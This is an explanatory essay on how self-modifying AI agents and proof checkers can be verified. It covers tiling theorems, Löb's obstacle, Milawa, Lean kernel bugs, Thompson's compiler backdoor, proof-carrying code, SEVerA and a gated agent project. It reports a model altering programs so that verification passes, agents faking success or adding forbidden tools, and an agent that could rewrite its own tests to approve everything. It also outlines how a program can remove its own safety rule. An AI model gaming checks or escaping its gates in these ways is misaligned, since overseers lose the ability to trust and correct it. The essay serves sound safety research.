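In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study agents that choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The parent agent no longer has to prove that every future action is safe. A design tiles if an agent with that design never prefers to replace it.

Many ordinary agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. Before the flip, such an agent would want to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent follows the policy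 it would have committed to before learning its situation, so it pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

The simplest theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. A policy is a table that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. Some of the actions are self-modifications, which overwrite other entries in the table. For example, an agent might rewrite itself in the morning so that it has to make a backup in the evening. Every policy has an effective version with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. In the effective version of this example, the agent behaves the same way outwardly in the morning but doesn't rewrite itself, and it still makes the backup in the evening.

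The fairness assumption says that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. The theorem says that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy:

1. Take any self-modifying policy *m*, and let *e* be its effective version.
2. *e* contains no self-modification, so its effective version is *e* itself.
3. *m* and *e* therefore have the same effective version, and by fairness they have the same expected utility.
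4. So *m* can't be better than every policy without self-modification, because it is no better than *e*.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the fairness assumption. That assumption fails if somebody rewards the agent for having certain code, for example a client who hires only agents that have removed their safety checks. The theorem also leaves out the usual reason for self-improvement. A coding agent edits its scaffold because the new code will find better answers or find them faster. In the theorem, the agent has already chosen the best entry for every observation and looks it up instantly, so better code would not help.

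The theorem also allows ties. Since *m* and *e* are equally good, the agent may still choose *m*, although its outward behaviour will be the same. Demski and colleagues make the more basic objection that one calculation fixes every action in advance, so the agent never has to trust a decision it can't predict. The difficulty with a smarter successor was having to trust such decisions.

### Agents that don't trust their other decisions

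A more realistic updateless agent chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets the first choice before making the second, though it knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red has an expected value of $4 and green $2. It presses red both times and gets $5, so it would be willing to rewrite itself to press green.

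Such a pattern can last. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* models one agent at different moments as separate players in a game. It gives an example in which the players keep punishing one another, and none would gain by being the only one to stop. Pressing red twice is stable in the same way.

Demski and colleagues exclude these cases from their second theorem by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as the action it would actually take. The button example violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the better policy but the agent judges pressing green to be the worse action. With this assumption and fairness, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues concede that the theorem is unsatisfying, since it more or less assumes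 that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Their third theorem uses narrower assumptions, under which the agent knows only that its later actions will come from the same decision rule, not what they will be. This is much closer to trusting a successor. But each self-modification may change only one entry in the table and can't trigger another modification. The agent must also know the value of its later choice before making it. Demski and colleagues compare this to a chess player who knows how good the next move will be without knowing the move.

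*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, weakens that last assumption. It shows that if the agent misjudges the value by at most ε, its preference for self-modification is also at most ε. It also shows that, under further conditions, the average error falls to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds. One version drops assumptions about how the agent's different decisions interact and instead assumes that the agent commits to keep exploring.

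The average error can approach zero even if the agent never stops making serious mistakes, for example in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. One bad self-modification may be enough to do lasting damage. Exploration adds another risk, because the agent must try every combination of ordinary actions again and again, though ever more rarely, and some of those could be actions that a spending cap is there to prevent.

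### How far this is from a trained network

The guarded chain, the construction with *k* and Weaver's logic concern agents that act on proofs, while the theorems in *Understanding Trust* and its follow-up concern agents that maximise expected utility. None of these results describes a trained neural network. A network has no list of axioms, and nobody can write down a utility function that it provably maximises. Training also changes a network's responses to many inputs at once, but the third theorem allows a self-modification to change the response to only one input.

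An updateless agent also needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. In *coherent care*, an essay on what decision theories should achieve, Demski calls this a real drawback, because it is unclear what an actual agent's prior would be or which mathematical truths it should already include. Demski was still looking for the next tiling theorem.

The 2026 paper *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces exact self-verification with a weaker goal, approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would not remove the limits that Moser and colleagues proved, because a parent that trusted all its successor's proofs still couldn't recognise every improvement.

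Demski has lost interest in the logical approach. In a discussion under *seeking collaborators*, Demski argues that proving probabilistic properties of a whole system is more promising than proving every action safe, but expects tiling theorems to need much more work before they offer practical advice. A commenter there suggests avoiding much of the difficulty by keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it produces grows more capable. Demski replies that if nobody understands the algorithm that training has produced, it might contain agents with their own views about self-improvement. Keeping the outer level fixed would not determine what those agents do.

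## How do proof checkers and compilers verify new versions of themselves?

Proof checkers and compilers are programs, so a proof checker can check a proof about its own replacement, and a compiler can translate its own source code. Several working systems do one or the other. Löb's theorem still applies to these systems. It prevents a consistent logic that includes arithmetic from proving that everything it proves is true, so their designers prove something weaker about the new version or carry out the proof in a stronger logic.

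### A checker that approves its replacement

Milawa is a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for a doctoral dissertation in 2009. Its core, the kernel, starts with a proof checker that accepts only the most basic steps of logic. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe a command called "switch" that replaces this checker with one the user has written. The kernel obeys only if the user has already proved the following statement, the fidelity claim, to the satisfaction of the current checker:

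*for every formula P, if the new checker accepts a proof of P, then there is a proof of P that the original checker would accept*

A new checker is useful because proofs made of basic steps are enormous. For example, the original checker has no rule that "A or B" implies "B or A". It does accept every formula of the form "not A or A", and it has a rule called cut, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". When C is A, cut gives "B or A". Davis wrote a small function that builds this derivation for any A and B, and proved that the original checker always accepts the result. The second checker can then treat the swap as a single step. It never has to build the longer proof because, as Moore points out in *Milawa*, proving that one exists is enough.

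Milawa goes through eleven checkers in this way. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, and Level 11 can run whole proof-search strategies as a single step. The first fidelity proof took up 1.7 gigabytes, and Davis had worried that it would be too large to construct. The later ones were manageable only because each checker allowed shorter proofs than the one before. To compare the levels, Davis and Myreen tried to build the same moderately difficult proof at each one. At Level 1 the attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11.

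The fidelity claim doesn't require the new checker to be better. Davis and Myreen remark that installing a checker that accepts no proofs at all would be perfectly safe, though useless. They chose which rules to add at each level by measuring which steps made proofs long. So Milawa requires proof that a change preserves a property, but its designers have to find out for themselves whether the change helps.

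### Why Löb's theorem does not block the switch

Let □*P* mean that the original checker would accept some proof of *P*. The fidelity claim is that if the new checker accepts a proof of *P*, then □*P*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent agent got stuck on the trust step, □*P* → *P*. The fidelity claim doesn't include that step. It only compares the two programs and doesn't imply that anything either of them accepts is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out proving it.

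When the new checker accepts a proof of *P*, Milawa's logic shows only that *P* is provable, but the kernel adds *P* itself to its list of theorems. The designers wrote this step from □*P* to *P* into the kernel's code as a rule. The logic can't prove in general that the rule is harmless, so somebody has to trust it on grounds outside the logic.

Proof checkers and compilers that verify new versions of themselves have to rely on more than their logic's consistency, because a consistent logic can still prove that a statement has a proof when it has none. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes the same distinction for Lean, where consistency is enough for claims that something never happens, but other theorems can also depend on the logic's soundness, meaning that it proves only true statements.

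Milawa's successors can all prove the same theorems, unlike the chain of agents in which each trusts only a logic weaker than its own. Even Level 11 proves nothing that Level 1 couldn't prove with enough time and memory.

The kernel also has to run the program that the proof is about. The fidelity claim concerns a mathematical function, but the kernel checks proofs by running a Lisp program, so Milawa creates both from the same definition. Some functions in the logic have no executable version, such as one that returns a proof whenever one exists. For these, the kernel installs a Lisp function that stops with an error, so it can't return an answer that differs from the logic's.

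### Who verifies the first checker?

According to Davis's dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, the Level 1 checker is simple enough for people to confirm by ordinary review that it is sound. Davis and Myreen later replaced much of that review with proofs in HOL4, a prover for higher-order logic, in which one can make statements about all functions and all sets. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's 1,700 lines of code follow that logic, and that Jitawa, the system that runs the code, executes it correctly. Together, these proofs show that the kernel can never accept a false statement, no matter how anyone uses the switch command.

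They wrote Jitawa because an ordinary Lisp system is far too large to verify. The source code for such systems is 15 to 50 megabytes, while many proof checkers have at most a few thousand lines that matter for soundness. Running all eleven levels on Jitawa took five days, about eight times as long as on a standard Lisp system. The result still depends on HOL4, on a mathematical description of the processor and on a short unverified program that allocates memory before Jitawa starts.

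A prover can also partly verify itself. In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used the prover HOL Light to study its own kernel, which has about 400 lines of code. As Davis and Myreen note, Harrison proved the logic sound and showed that a simplified version of the code follows it. That version left out the rules for making new definitions.

Harrison needed an extra assumption to prove in HOL Light that its own logic is consistent. One way to show that a logic is consistent is to describe a collection of sets in which all its axioms are true. Higher-order logic starts with an infinite set. It can form the set of all subsets of that set, which is larger, then the set of all subsets of that, and so on for any fixed number of rounds. But it can't gather the results of all the rounds into one collection, which it would need to describe itself. Harrison therefore added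 an axiom saying that a large enough set exists. HOL Light can then prove that its ordinary logic is consistent, whereas without the axiom it can do this only for a weaker logic that lacks the infinite set.

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar went further in 2015, with self-modifying agents in mind. They used HOL4 and a similar assumption about large sets to prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" for particular statements *P*. This trust step doesn't contradict Löb's theorem because "provable" here means provable without the extra assumption. A prover with the assumption can trust one without it, just as *T*<sub>1</sub> can trust *T*<sub>0</sub>. By assuming an endless hierarchy of ever larger sets, they also adapted the method to systems that replace themselves.

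Each extra assumption raises the same question. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* observes that a stronger theory can prove the first one consistent, but proving that theory consistent takes a still stronger one, and so on without end. In practice people stop at a logic that mathematicians have studied for a long time, which seems reasonable because software bugs are much more likely to cause trouble than a contradiction in higher-order logic.

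### Verifying Lean in Lean

Lean is the system most likely to serve as the checker in a proof gate today, but its own checker, the kernel, is only partly verified. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a second version of the kernel, written in Lean so that its properties can be proved in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original.

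Carneiro has proved that the central functions follow Lean's typing rules as long as the set of definitions stays fixed, but the proofs rely on some conjectures about those rules. Carneiro gave a proof of several of these conjectures in an earlier paper, but it contained an error that nobody has yet repaired. The code for adding new definitions is still unverified, as is the code for inductive types, which are data types such as lists and trees whose members are built up step by step. Carneiro doesn't expect to prove in Lean that Lean is sound, because Gödel's theorem rules that out. The most anyone can hope for is a proof that Lean is consistent if set theory with certain very large sets is consistent. Carneiro wrote such a proof on paper for the previous version of Lean, but no one has formalised it, according to POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the announcement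 of a conference talk.

The verification is unfinished, but it has already exposed a bug that someone could have used to prove a contradiction. Lean's kernel stores a 20-bit number with each expression, which it uses to tell quickly whether the expression contains unbound variables. Carneiro couldn't prove that this number was always right, and found that it overflowed in an expression with millions of nested layers. The code then printed an error message and carried on with zero, meaning "no unbound variables". Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

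A worse bug came to light in July 2026. On the 25th, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it although the proof was invalid. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain inductive types. Nanoda, an independent checker written in another language, did check that part, but its version from a week earlier had an unrelated bug that the same proof also exploited. According to Lean's release note (2026), the flaw could get an invalid proof past even the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

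Lean4Lean had the same flaw because its code for inductive types is a port of the original. Carneiro had copied the original's structure so that a proof about one would be evidence about the other. The shared structure makes Lean4Lean a poor independent check until the proof is finished, and the July bug was in a part that Carneiro had not yet verified.

AI systems are now good at finding such bugs. Lean (2026) credits another July discovery to a researcher working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A later release fixed three more problems that OpenAI had found through adversarial testing with AI. Lean reports that an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits for one of these, and nanoda caught both. But nanoda accepted a bogus proof based on another of the flaws, though Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean would have rejected it. Using several checkers helps if they are really different.

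### A compiler that compiles itself

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to a particular program whenever it compiles it, and inserts the code that does this into any new version of itself. The back door then doesn't need to appear in the source code of either program, so reading the source won't reveal it, and recompiling everything with the existing compiler won't remove it.

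Chlipala proposes self-compiling compilers as a test case for safe self-improvement. A proof that the compiler preserves the behaviour of every program also covers the compiler's own source code. When the compiler translates itself, the new version therefore behaves like the old one and has the same guarantee, and by induction so does the version produced in each later round.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise here, because a compiler doesn't decide what to do by looking for proofs. The theorem is about how the compiler transforms programs, and the new version can be much faster as long as it does the same job. Chlipala wants to extend this to compilers that search through many possible translations in parallel. Such a compiler could use the time it saves to search further, so improvements could build on one another.

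A proof about the source code alone would not stop Thompson's attack, because the source code in his example contains no back door. The existing compiler that produces the first working copy could insert one. CakeML's developers avoided this problem by running CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, on its own source code inside HOL4, which produced machine code and a theorem that this code implements the compiler. An attacker would now have to corrupt HOL4 or the software that runs it. CakeML is still unusual in this respect. According to Chlipala, the best-known verified compiler, CompCert, can't compile itself because it is written in a different language from the one it translates.

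Candle, which appeared in 2022, is a verified version of the HOL Light prover, written in CakeML and compiled with this verified compiler. Its developers proved that every theorem its machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. Like Harrison's proof, theirs is limited by the assumption that there is a collection of sets rich enough to interpret the logic.

| System | What its developers proved | Logic used for the proof | What they assume |
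|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa, Levels 2 to 11 | Each checker accepts only what Level 1 could prove | Milawa's own | Level 1 and its logic are sound |
| Milawa's kernel | It never accepts a false statement | Higher-order logic, in HOL4 | HOL4, the processor model and a small start-up program |
| HOL Light (Harrison) | The logic is sound, and a simplified kernel follows it | Higher-order logic plus one axiom | A very large set exists |
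| Reflection in HOL (Fallenstein and Kumar) | If *P* is provable, then *P* | Higher-order logic plus an axiom, in HOL4 | A very large set exists |
| CakeML | Compiled programs behave as their source code says, though they may run out of memory | Higher-order logic, in HOL4 | HOL4, the processor model and the code for input and output |
| Candle | Every theorem it outputs is valid | Higher-order logic, in HOL4 | A rich enough collection of sets, and everything CakeML assumes |
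| Lean4Lean | Its central functions follow Lean's typing rules | Lean's own | Unproved conjectures about those rules |

Induction preserves only what the theorem covers, and Chlipala warns of two things that a theorem about correct output can leave out. One is nondeterminism, where a specification allows several correct answers. If a specification lets an email server list an employee's messages in any order, the server could choose the order according to what is in the boss's inbox, and so leak secrets while still meeting the specification. A compiler has even more freedom, because most programs have many correct translations. If several companies used the same compiler, its choices for one could reveal another's code. Forbidding choice would also forbid new optimisations, so Chlipala suggests requiring the compiler to choose by a fixed rule that can depend only on information that isn't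 secret.

The other warning concerns side channels, which reveal information through something other than the answer. An email server could return identical lists in both cases but take longer when the boss's inbox is full. Even if the total time is the same, another program on the same machine might detect when the server writes to memory. A specification can include running time, but only if its writer thinks to include it. A compiler could acquire a leak like this in any round of self-compilation, and the original theorem would still be true.

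### Does the obstacle arise at a gate?

If a fixed checker sits outside the agent, no version of the agent has to vouch for the proofs that later versions will find. Suppose people choose a logic and a checker, and put both where the agent can't write to them. Version 1 of the agent proposes version 2, with a proof that version 2's payment code never lets spending exceed 100. The checker accepts the proof. Later, version 2 proposes version 3 with a proof of its own, and the checker examines that one too. No version has to prove that the logic is sound, because people decided to trust it at the start.

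The obstacle would return if the designers wrote a specification that required spending to stay within 100 even after every later change that the gate accepts. Version 1 would then have to prove that whatever the gate accepts is safe, which is the trust step again, for the gate's own logic. It is better to have each proof cover one version and let people do the induction over versions themselves.

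The obstacle also returns if the agent may replace the checker. The agent can handle a faster checker for the same logic by proving Milawa's fidelity claim. But a checker with a stronger logic accepts some statements that can't be proved in the old logic, so the fidelity claim is false. The old logic usually can't show that the new axioms are true, so someone outside has to decide whether to believe them. Amin's design avoids this case because it lets acceptance policies change but keeps the proof checker fixed.

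The Lean bugs show a more immediate danger. If a fixed checker has a bug, an agent can get a bad change past it, but people can repair the checker and recheck earlier changes. If the agent can also replace the checker, it could use the bug to "prove" the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything. Repairing the original checker then wouldn't help, because the gate would no longer use it. This is close to Thompson's attack, where cleaning up the source code comes too late. Checkers do need updating, as the repeated fixes to Lean in 2026 show, but only people should have permission to install the updates.

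### Is one fixed level enough?

A reader of Chlipala's essay objected that verification for safe self-improvement would have to solve both Thompson's problem and the Löbian obstacle. The reader was working on a solution based on Dan Willard's axiom systems, which can prove their own consistency because they leave out part of ordinary arithmetic. Chlipala replied that one can choose a single formal system at the start and never change it. Every new program would come with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists, and nobody would have to develop a new system or prove it consistent.

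For a gate on ordinary code, Chlipala is right. The second option needs slightly more trust than the first because it accepts a proof that a proof exists, a step that Milawa's kernel takes outside its logic. A fixed system also can never prove some true statements, but proofs about payments and file permissions are unlikely to need them.

The disagreement between Demski and a commenter on *seeking collaborators* is harder to settle, because the fixed level there is a learning algorithm. Besides the worry about agents forming inside the trained system, Demski argued that knowing what the algorithm would eventually converge to doesn't help, since interesting systems take too long to converge. The commenter answered that a good enough guarantee about the whole system would already imply that its inner parts were too limited to improve themselves.

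That may be true, but nobody has such a guarantee. Keeping a training algorithm fixed gives much less protection than keeping a proof checker fixed, because a proof checker can examine every line of a proposed program, while a training algorithm doesn't examine the behaviour of the network it produces.

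## How does a proof gate on agent code work in practice?

The idea of requiring untrusted code to come with a proof is thirty years old. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied it to operating systems. Some applications run faster if they can load small pieces of their own code into the kernel, the core program that controls the machine, but a faulty piece could crash the whole system. Under the paper's scheme, called proof-carrying code, the kernel publishes a safety policy. The code's supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the code.

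Necula and Lee tested this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages to pass on to an application. Suppose the policy lets a filter read only from the message it has received, and every message is at least 64 bytes long. A filter that reads the first 16 bytes needs only a proof that 16 is at most 64. A filter that takes a number from the message and reads at that position must first check that the position is within the message's length, because the number could be anything. The proof then shows that the read happens only if the check succeeds. The kernel must derive what needs proving from the code itself, because otherwise a supplier could attach a valid proof about some other program.

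Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was needed only once. The filter then ran with no safety checks and was faster than filters that relied on the usual protections of the time. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help, but Necula and Lee sometimes had to supply a new axiom about arithmetic. At a gate for agents, only people should add axioms, because an agent could add a false one that makes its change look safe.

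*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post about agents that exchange code, compares proofs with two more familiar defences, digital signatures and sandboxes. A signature shows who supplied a program, but the supplier may be malicious or careless. In one well-known case, a new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and hid an attack in it that worked only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. A sandbox restricts what a program can touch while it runs, but it can't show that the program's answers are right, and often it can only stop a misbehaving program halfway. A proof can settle these matters before the program runs, provided that the policy covers them. Most of the early work on proof-carrying code covered only memory safety, meaning that a program stays within the memory it may use.

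### Changing the rules of a language

A packet filter is added to a kernel that stays the same, but a self-modifying agent may also try to change the program that runs its other programs. Amin built an example using a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs the one below it, and a program at the bottom can change the interpreter running it.

Languages with this ability date from the 1980s and have proved very hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that in one such setting, two programs are interchangeable only if their text is identical apart from variable names. Even replacing 1 + 1 with 2 could change what a program does, because another part of the program might inspect the text.

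Programs in Amin's language consist of lists. The list (+ 1 2) applies the function + to 1 and 2, giving 3. The list (2 3 4) normally has no value, because 2 is not a function. The interpreter keeps its rule for applying functions in an ordinary memory cell, so a program can propose a different rule. In Amin's example, the new rule treats a number as multiplication by that number, so (2 3 4) gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

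The gate accepts a new rule only with a Lean-checked proof that it is a conservative extension of the old one, meaning that everything that had a value before keeps the same value. The multiplication rule passes because it only affects lists that begin with a number, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. A second proposal, to double every numeric result, would change (+ 1 2) to 6, so no proof exists and the gate rejects the change before it takes effect.

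By induction, the hundredth version keeps all the results of the first. But a policy of preserving existing results is awkward for an agent meant to improve itself. It rejects bug fixes, since correcting a wrong answer changes a result, and it doesn't limit what previously meaningless expressions can now do. The same structure works with other policies, such as passing a type check or meeting a written specification. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can't work.

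### Random search with a verified filter

Amin's proposer has to supply the proof. If the gate's task is narrow enough, the gate can determine whether the change is correct without being given a proof. CryptOpt, a program that speeds up cryptographic code, works this way.

CryptOpt builds on Fiat Cryptography, a compiler for cryptographic arithmetic. Its developers proved that the code it produces computes the right mathematical functions, and all the major web browsers use it for parts of their secure connections. In early versions of Fiat Cryptography, an ordinary compiler did the last stage of translation, and the result was significantly slower than the best handwritten code. CryptOpt replaces that stage with a random search. It repeatedly makes a small change to the low-level program, such as moving an instruction, times the new version on the actual processor and keeps whichever version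 is faster.

Each change should preserve what the program computes, but a bug in the search could produce a change that doesn't. So a separate equivalence checker compares the fastest version with the program that Fiat Cryptography produced, and accepts it only if both compute the same function. The developers proved the checker itself correct in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, so nobody has to trust the search. Some of the resulting code set speed records.

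No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs, so the developers designed the checker and the search together. The search makes only changes that the checker can follow, so a correct program should never fail the check.

A language model could suggest the changes instead of the random search, and the guarantee would be the same. But CryptOpt treats the original program as a complete specification of what the new one must compute, and not every change to an agent fits that pattern. A faster JSON parser for an agent's scaffold would fit well, but a new way of planning tasks would not, because it is meant to change how the agent behaves.

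### Contracts around a language model

Most of an agent's behaviour comes from a model whose output nobody can predict, so a proof about the scaffold has to hold whatever the model writes. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, describe a system that achieves this. A planner model writes complete agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the system keeps only those that the verifier can prove correct. The user supplies a specification and a reward. If *f* is the agent program, the system looks for the *f* with the highest average reward on some training examples, subject to this condition:

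*for every input x, if Φ(x) then Ψ(x, f(x))*

Here Φ describes the valid inputs and Ψ the acceptable outputs. The system proves that the condition holds and measures the reward, so it never has to prove that one agent is better than another.

The agent program can't call a model directly. Each call goes through a wrapper with its own contract, which states what the output must satisfy:

1. The wrapper builds a prompt and gets an output from the model.
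2. A checker tests the output against the contract. If it passes, the wrapper returns it.
3. If it fails, the wrapper tries again, up to a fixed limit (five attempts in the experiments).
4. If every attempt fails, a piece of ordinary code, the fallback, produces the output instead. The verifier has already proved that the fallback meets the contract.

In one task, the agent receives a Dafny program and has to add annotations that help the verifier prove it correct. The contract requires the output to be a valid program that differs from the original only in its annotations. The fallback returns the original program unchanged, which meets the contract but doesn't help the verifier.

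The guarantee still holds after retraining because every output has either passed the checker or come from the fallback, and in both cases it meets the contract, whatever the model's weights. Retraining can change how often the agent uses the fallback. The proof about the whole agent relies only on the contracts, so it still holds too.

A proof can cover every possible result of training, as in a small example from symbolic regression, where a program has to recover an unknown formula from noisy data. The specification requires the answer to be at least *x*<sup>0.8</sup> when *x* is between 0 and 1, and at least √*x* when *x* is 1 or more. Small neural networks choose the constants, and wrappers keep each constant within a stated range.

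The verifier rejected one candidate program, *ax* + *b* with *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, because training might set both to 0 and the answer would then always be 0. Another candidate was *ax*<sup>*d*</sup>, with *a* between 1 and 1.5 and *d* between 0.5 and 0.8. When *x* is below 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger value, so *x*<sup>*d*</sup> is at least *x*<sup>0.8</sup>. When *x* is above 1, a larger exponent gives a larger value, so *x*<sup>*d*</sup> is at least √*x*. Multiplying by *a*, which is at least 1, can't make the result smaller. Every permitted choice of *a* and *d* therefore meets the specification, and training can use whichever values fit the data best. Training produced *a* = 1.11 and *d* = 0.503, close to the true formula, √(1.23*x*), which is about 1.11*x*<sup>0.5</sup>.

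### What the contracts did for performance

Banerjee and colleagues also tested the system on larger tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each system completed and, in brackets, the percentage of cases in which it broke the specification.

| Task | Model alone | Best competing system | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs (HumanEvalDafny) | 73.7 (8.1) | 86.9 (4.0) | 97.0 (0) |
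| Annotating programs (DafnyBench) | 68.7 (10.3) | 81.6 (8.2) | 89.1 (0) |
| Customer service, retail (τ²-bench) | 11.3 (76.3) | 42.2 (0) | 53.6 (0) |
| Customer service, airline (τ²-bench) | 13.2 (68.4) | 39.4 (0) | 52.6 (0) |
| Turning word problems into formulas (GSM-Symbolic) | 38.3 (10.6) | 44.7 (2.1) | 66.0 (0) |

The proofs guarantee the zeros, so the completion rates are more informative. The strict rules seem to have made the agent more useful. The same search completed 97.0% of the HumanEvalDafny tasks when the planner worked with the specification and 84.8% when it worked without it. In the airline task, it completed 52.6% with the specification and 44.7% without it, and without it the agent broke the airline's policies in a quarter of the conversations. A likely reason is that the verifier discards bad candidates early and its error messages show the planner what to fix.

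The annotation task also shows the kind of cheating that a specification can prevent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone, produced programs that passed verification in 76.8% of the HumanEvalDafny tasks, but it had altered the program itself in some of these, so the real success rate was only 73.7%. Models sometimes change a variable's starting value, for example, which makes the program easier to verify.

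Some of the tests were small. The airline test had 38 tasks after the researchers set aside others for training and as examples for the planner. SEVerA with a small open model beat the best competing system by 52.6% to 47.3%, even when that system used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the difference was two tasks. The experiments also provide little evidence about retraining large models. Banerjee and colleagues couldn't train Claude in the annotation tasks because its weights are not public, and they found training too expensive for the customer-service tasks. They fine-tuned a language model only on the word problems, where its correct answers rose from 25 to 31 out of 47, with no violations before or after.

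They also prove a limited result about improvement. If the reward always favours an acceptable output over an unacceptable one, a program can check the specification directly, and a fallback exists, then some verified agent scores at least as well as the model alone. That agent passes on the model's acceptable outputs and replaces the others with the fallback, which scores higher. This is one of the few cases where someone can prove that a change to an agent doesn't make it worse, but the proof works only because the reward already counts rule-breaking as the worst outcome. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the planner will find a better agent than this one.

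The guarantee depends on several things that the system doesn't prove. The user's checkers and other library functions must behave as their contracts state, the axioms about them must be true, and the tool that translates the verified Dafny program into Python must preserve its meaning. The specifications also can't yet limit resources such as model calls, tokens or running time, so the system couldn't enforce a spending cap like the one in the earlier example. Only the agent programs evolve, while the planner, verifier and search procedure stay fixed.

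### Proving the outputs instead of the agent

If every output comes with its own proof, it may not be necessary to prove anything about the agent's code. The theorem-proving agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* work this way. Their code only has to pass some basic tests, and a fixed program that they can't alter uses Lean to check which theorems they have solved.

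The fixed program takes several precautions against agents faking success. It ignores an agent's own report and checks the returned proof against the original theorem. It rejects proofs that contain the placeholders Lean allows in unfinished proofs, or new top-level commands, which an agent could use to substitute an easier theorem. The agents' code runs in a separate process on a copy of the files. If an agent tampers with the protected files, the system undoes or rejects the change and records it.

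Over 15 generations, the share of held-out problems the agents solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%, though not steadily. The practice problems got harder as the agents improved. In a comparison run where the practice problems stayed the same, the best agent reached 32.0%. With only one run of each kind, chance may account for part of the difference.

Many of the rewrites made the agents worse. In one branch, an agent added tools that tried to start new processes, which the fixed program forbids. Its successor removed them and solved only 13% of its practice problems. These bad rewrites did no harm, because a worse agent proves fewer theorems but still can't get credit for a false one. A proof gate on the agents' code would have slowed the search without making the results more reliable.

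Checking the output works for mathematics because a proof is the whole product. Nobody can check a reply to a customer or a research plan in the same way. Checking the output also doesn't cover what the code does while producing it. An agent could delete files while producing a valid proof, and only isolating its process would limit the damage.

### A proof gate dropped after a day

The Loom project shows how a proof gate can be passed over before anyone builds it. On 11 March 2026, *Loom in Lean* proposed using Lean's type checker to check an agent's changes to its own code, starting with the code for its memory. Each kind of memory would have its own invariants. For example, the agent couldn't store a fact about the world, such as which operating system a server runs, without an expiry date. It also couldn't alter its record of a past event, only add a correction. Code that broke these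 rules would not compile.

The post listed several ways this could fail. The rules might be too rigid for real conversations, for example when a user who prefers metric units asks for imperial ones in one recipe. The agent might write code that satisfies every rule but does nothing useful, such as a memory search that always returns an empty list. Any program that wrote directly to the database would bypass the verified code. And if each check took minutes, the agent could try far fewer changes.

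The plan was dropped for a different reason. The next day, the author added a note that the project had installed ByteRover, an existing memory system that solved the problem without a theorem prover. This is little evidence about whether proof gates work, since nobody had tried one, but it does show that they compete with unverified tools that are ready to use. The verified memory would have taken an estimated one to two weeks to prototype, while ByteRover was already running, and the author had never had a pressing need for the guarantee.

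The replacement design, in *The Prime and the Lab* (2026), relies on isolation. The working agent proposes a change, and a supervisor program starts a modified copy in a separate virtual machine. The agent sends test requests to the copy and then decides whether the copy should take over. If not, the supervisor deletes the copy. The supervisor keeps every earlier version so a person can restore one.

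The author now relies on the container for safety instead of the programming language. The container limits what a bad version can do during the test, but after the switch the new version does the real work with the real tools, so the quality of the test matters a great deal. In the first version of this design, a copy passes if it starts and answers without errors. The author had criticised this standard a day earlier because it misses changes that make the agent slightly worse without crashing it.

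*The Prime and the Lab* also points out a more serious weakness. The agent chooses its own tests and may modify the code that chooses them. It could end up with a version that approves everything, so every later change would go through untested. For now the only protection is that the supervisor logs each decision for a person to review. The author suggests that a later version include a set of tests the agent can't change.

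### What the agent must not be able to change

There is a general argument that no rule is secure if it sits inside code that the agent can rewrite. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove a version of it for programs that can read their own source, write a modified version and then run that version. Choose any text you like as the target, such as the same program without its safety rule. The program can reach it as follows:

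1. The program sets aside part of its source as a data area with no effect on its behaviour.
2. At each step, it replaces the contents of this area with the next item in a list of all possible texts, shortest first. After finitely many steps, the area holds the target text.
3. In one last step, the program replaces itself with that text.

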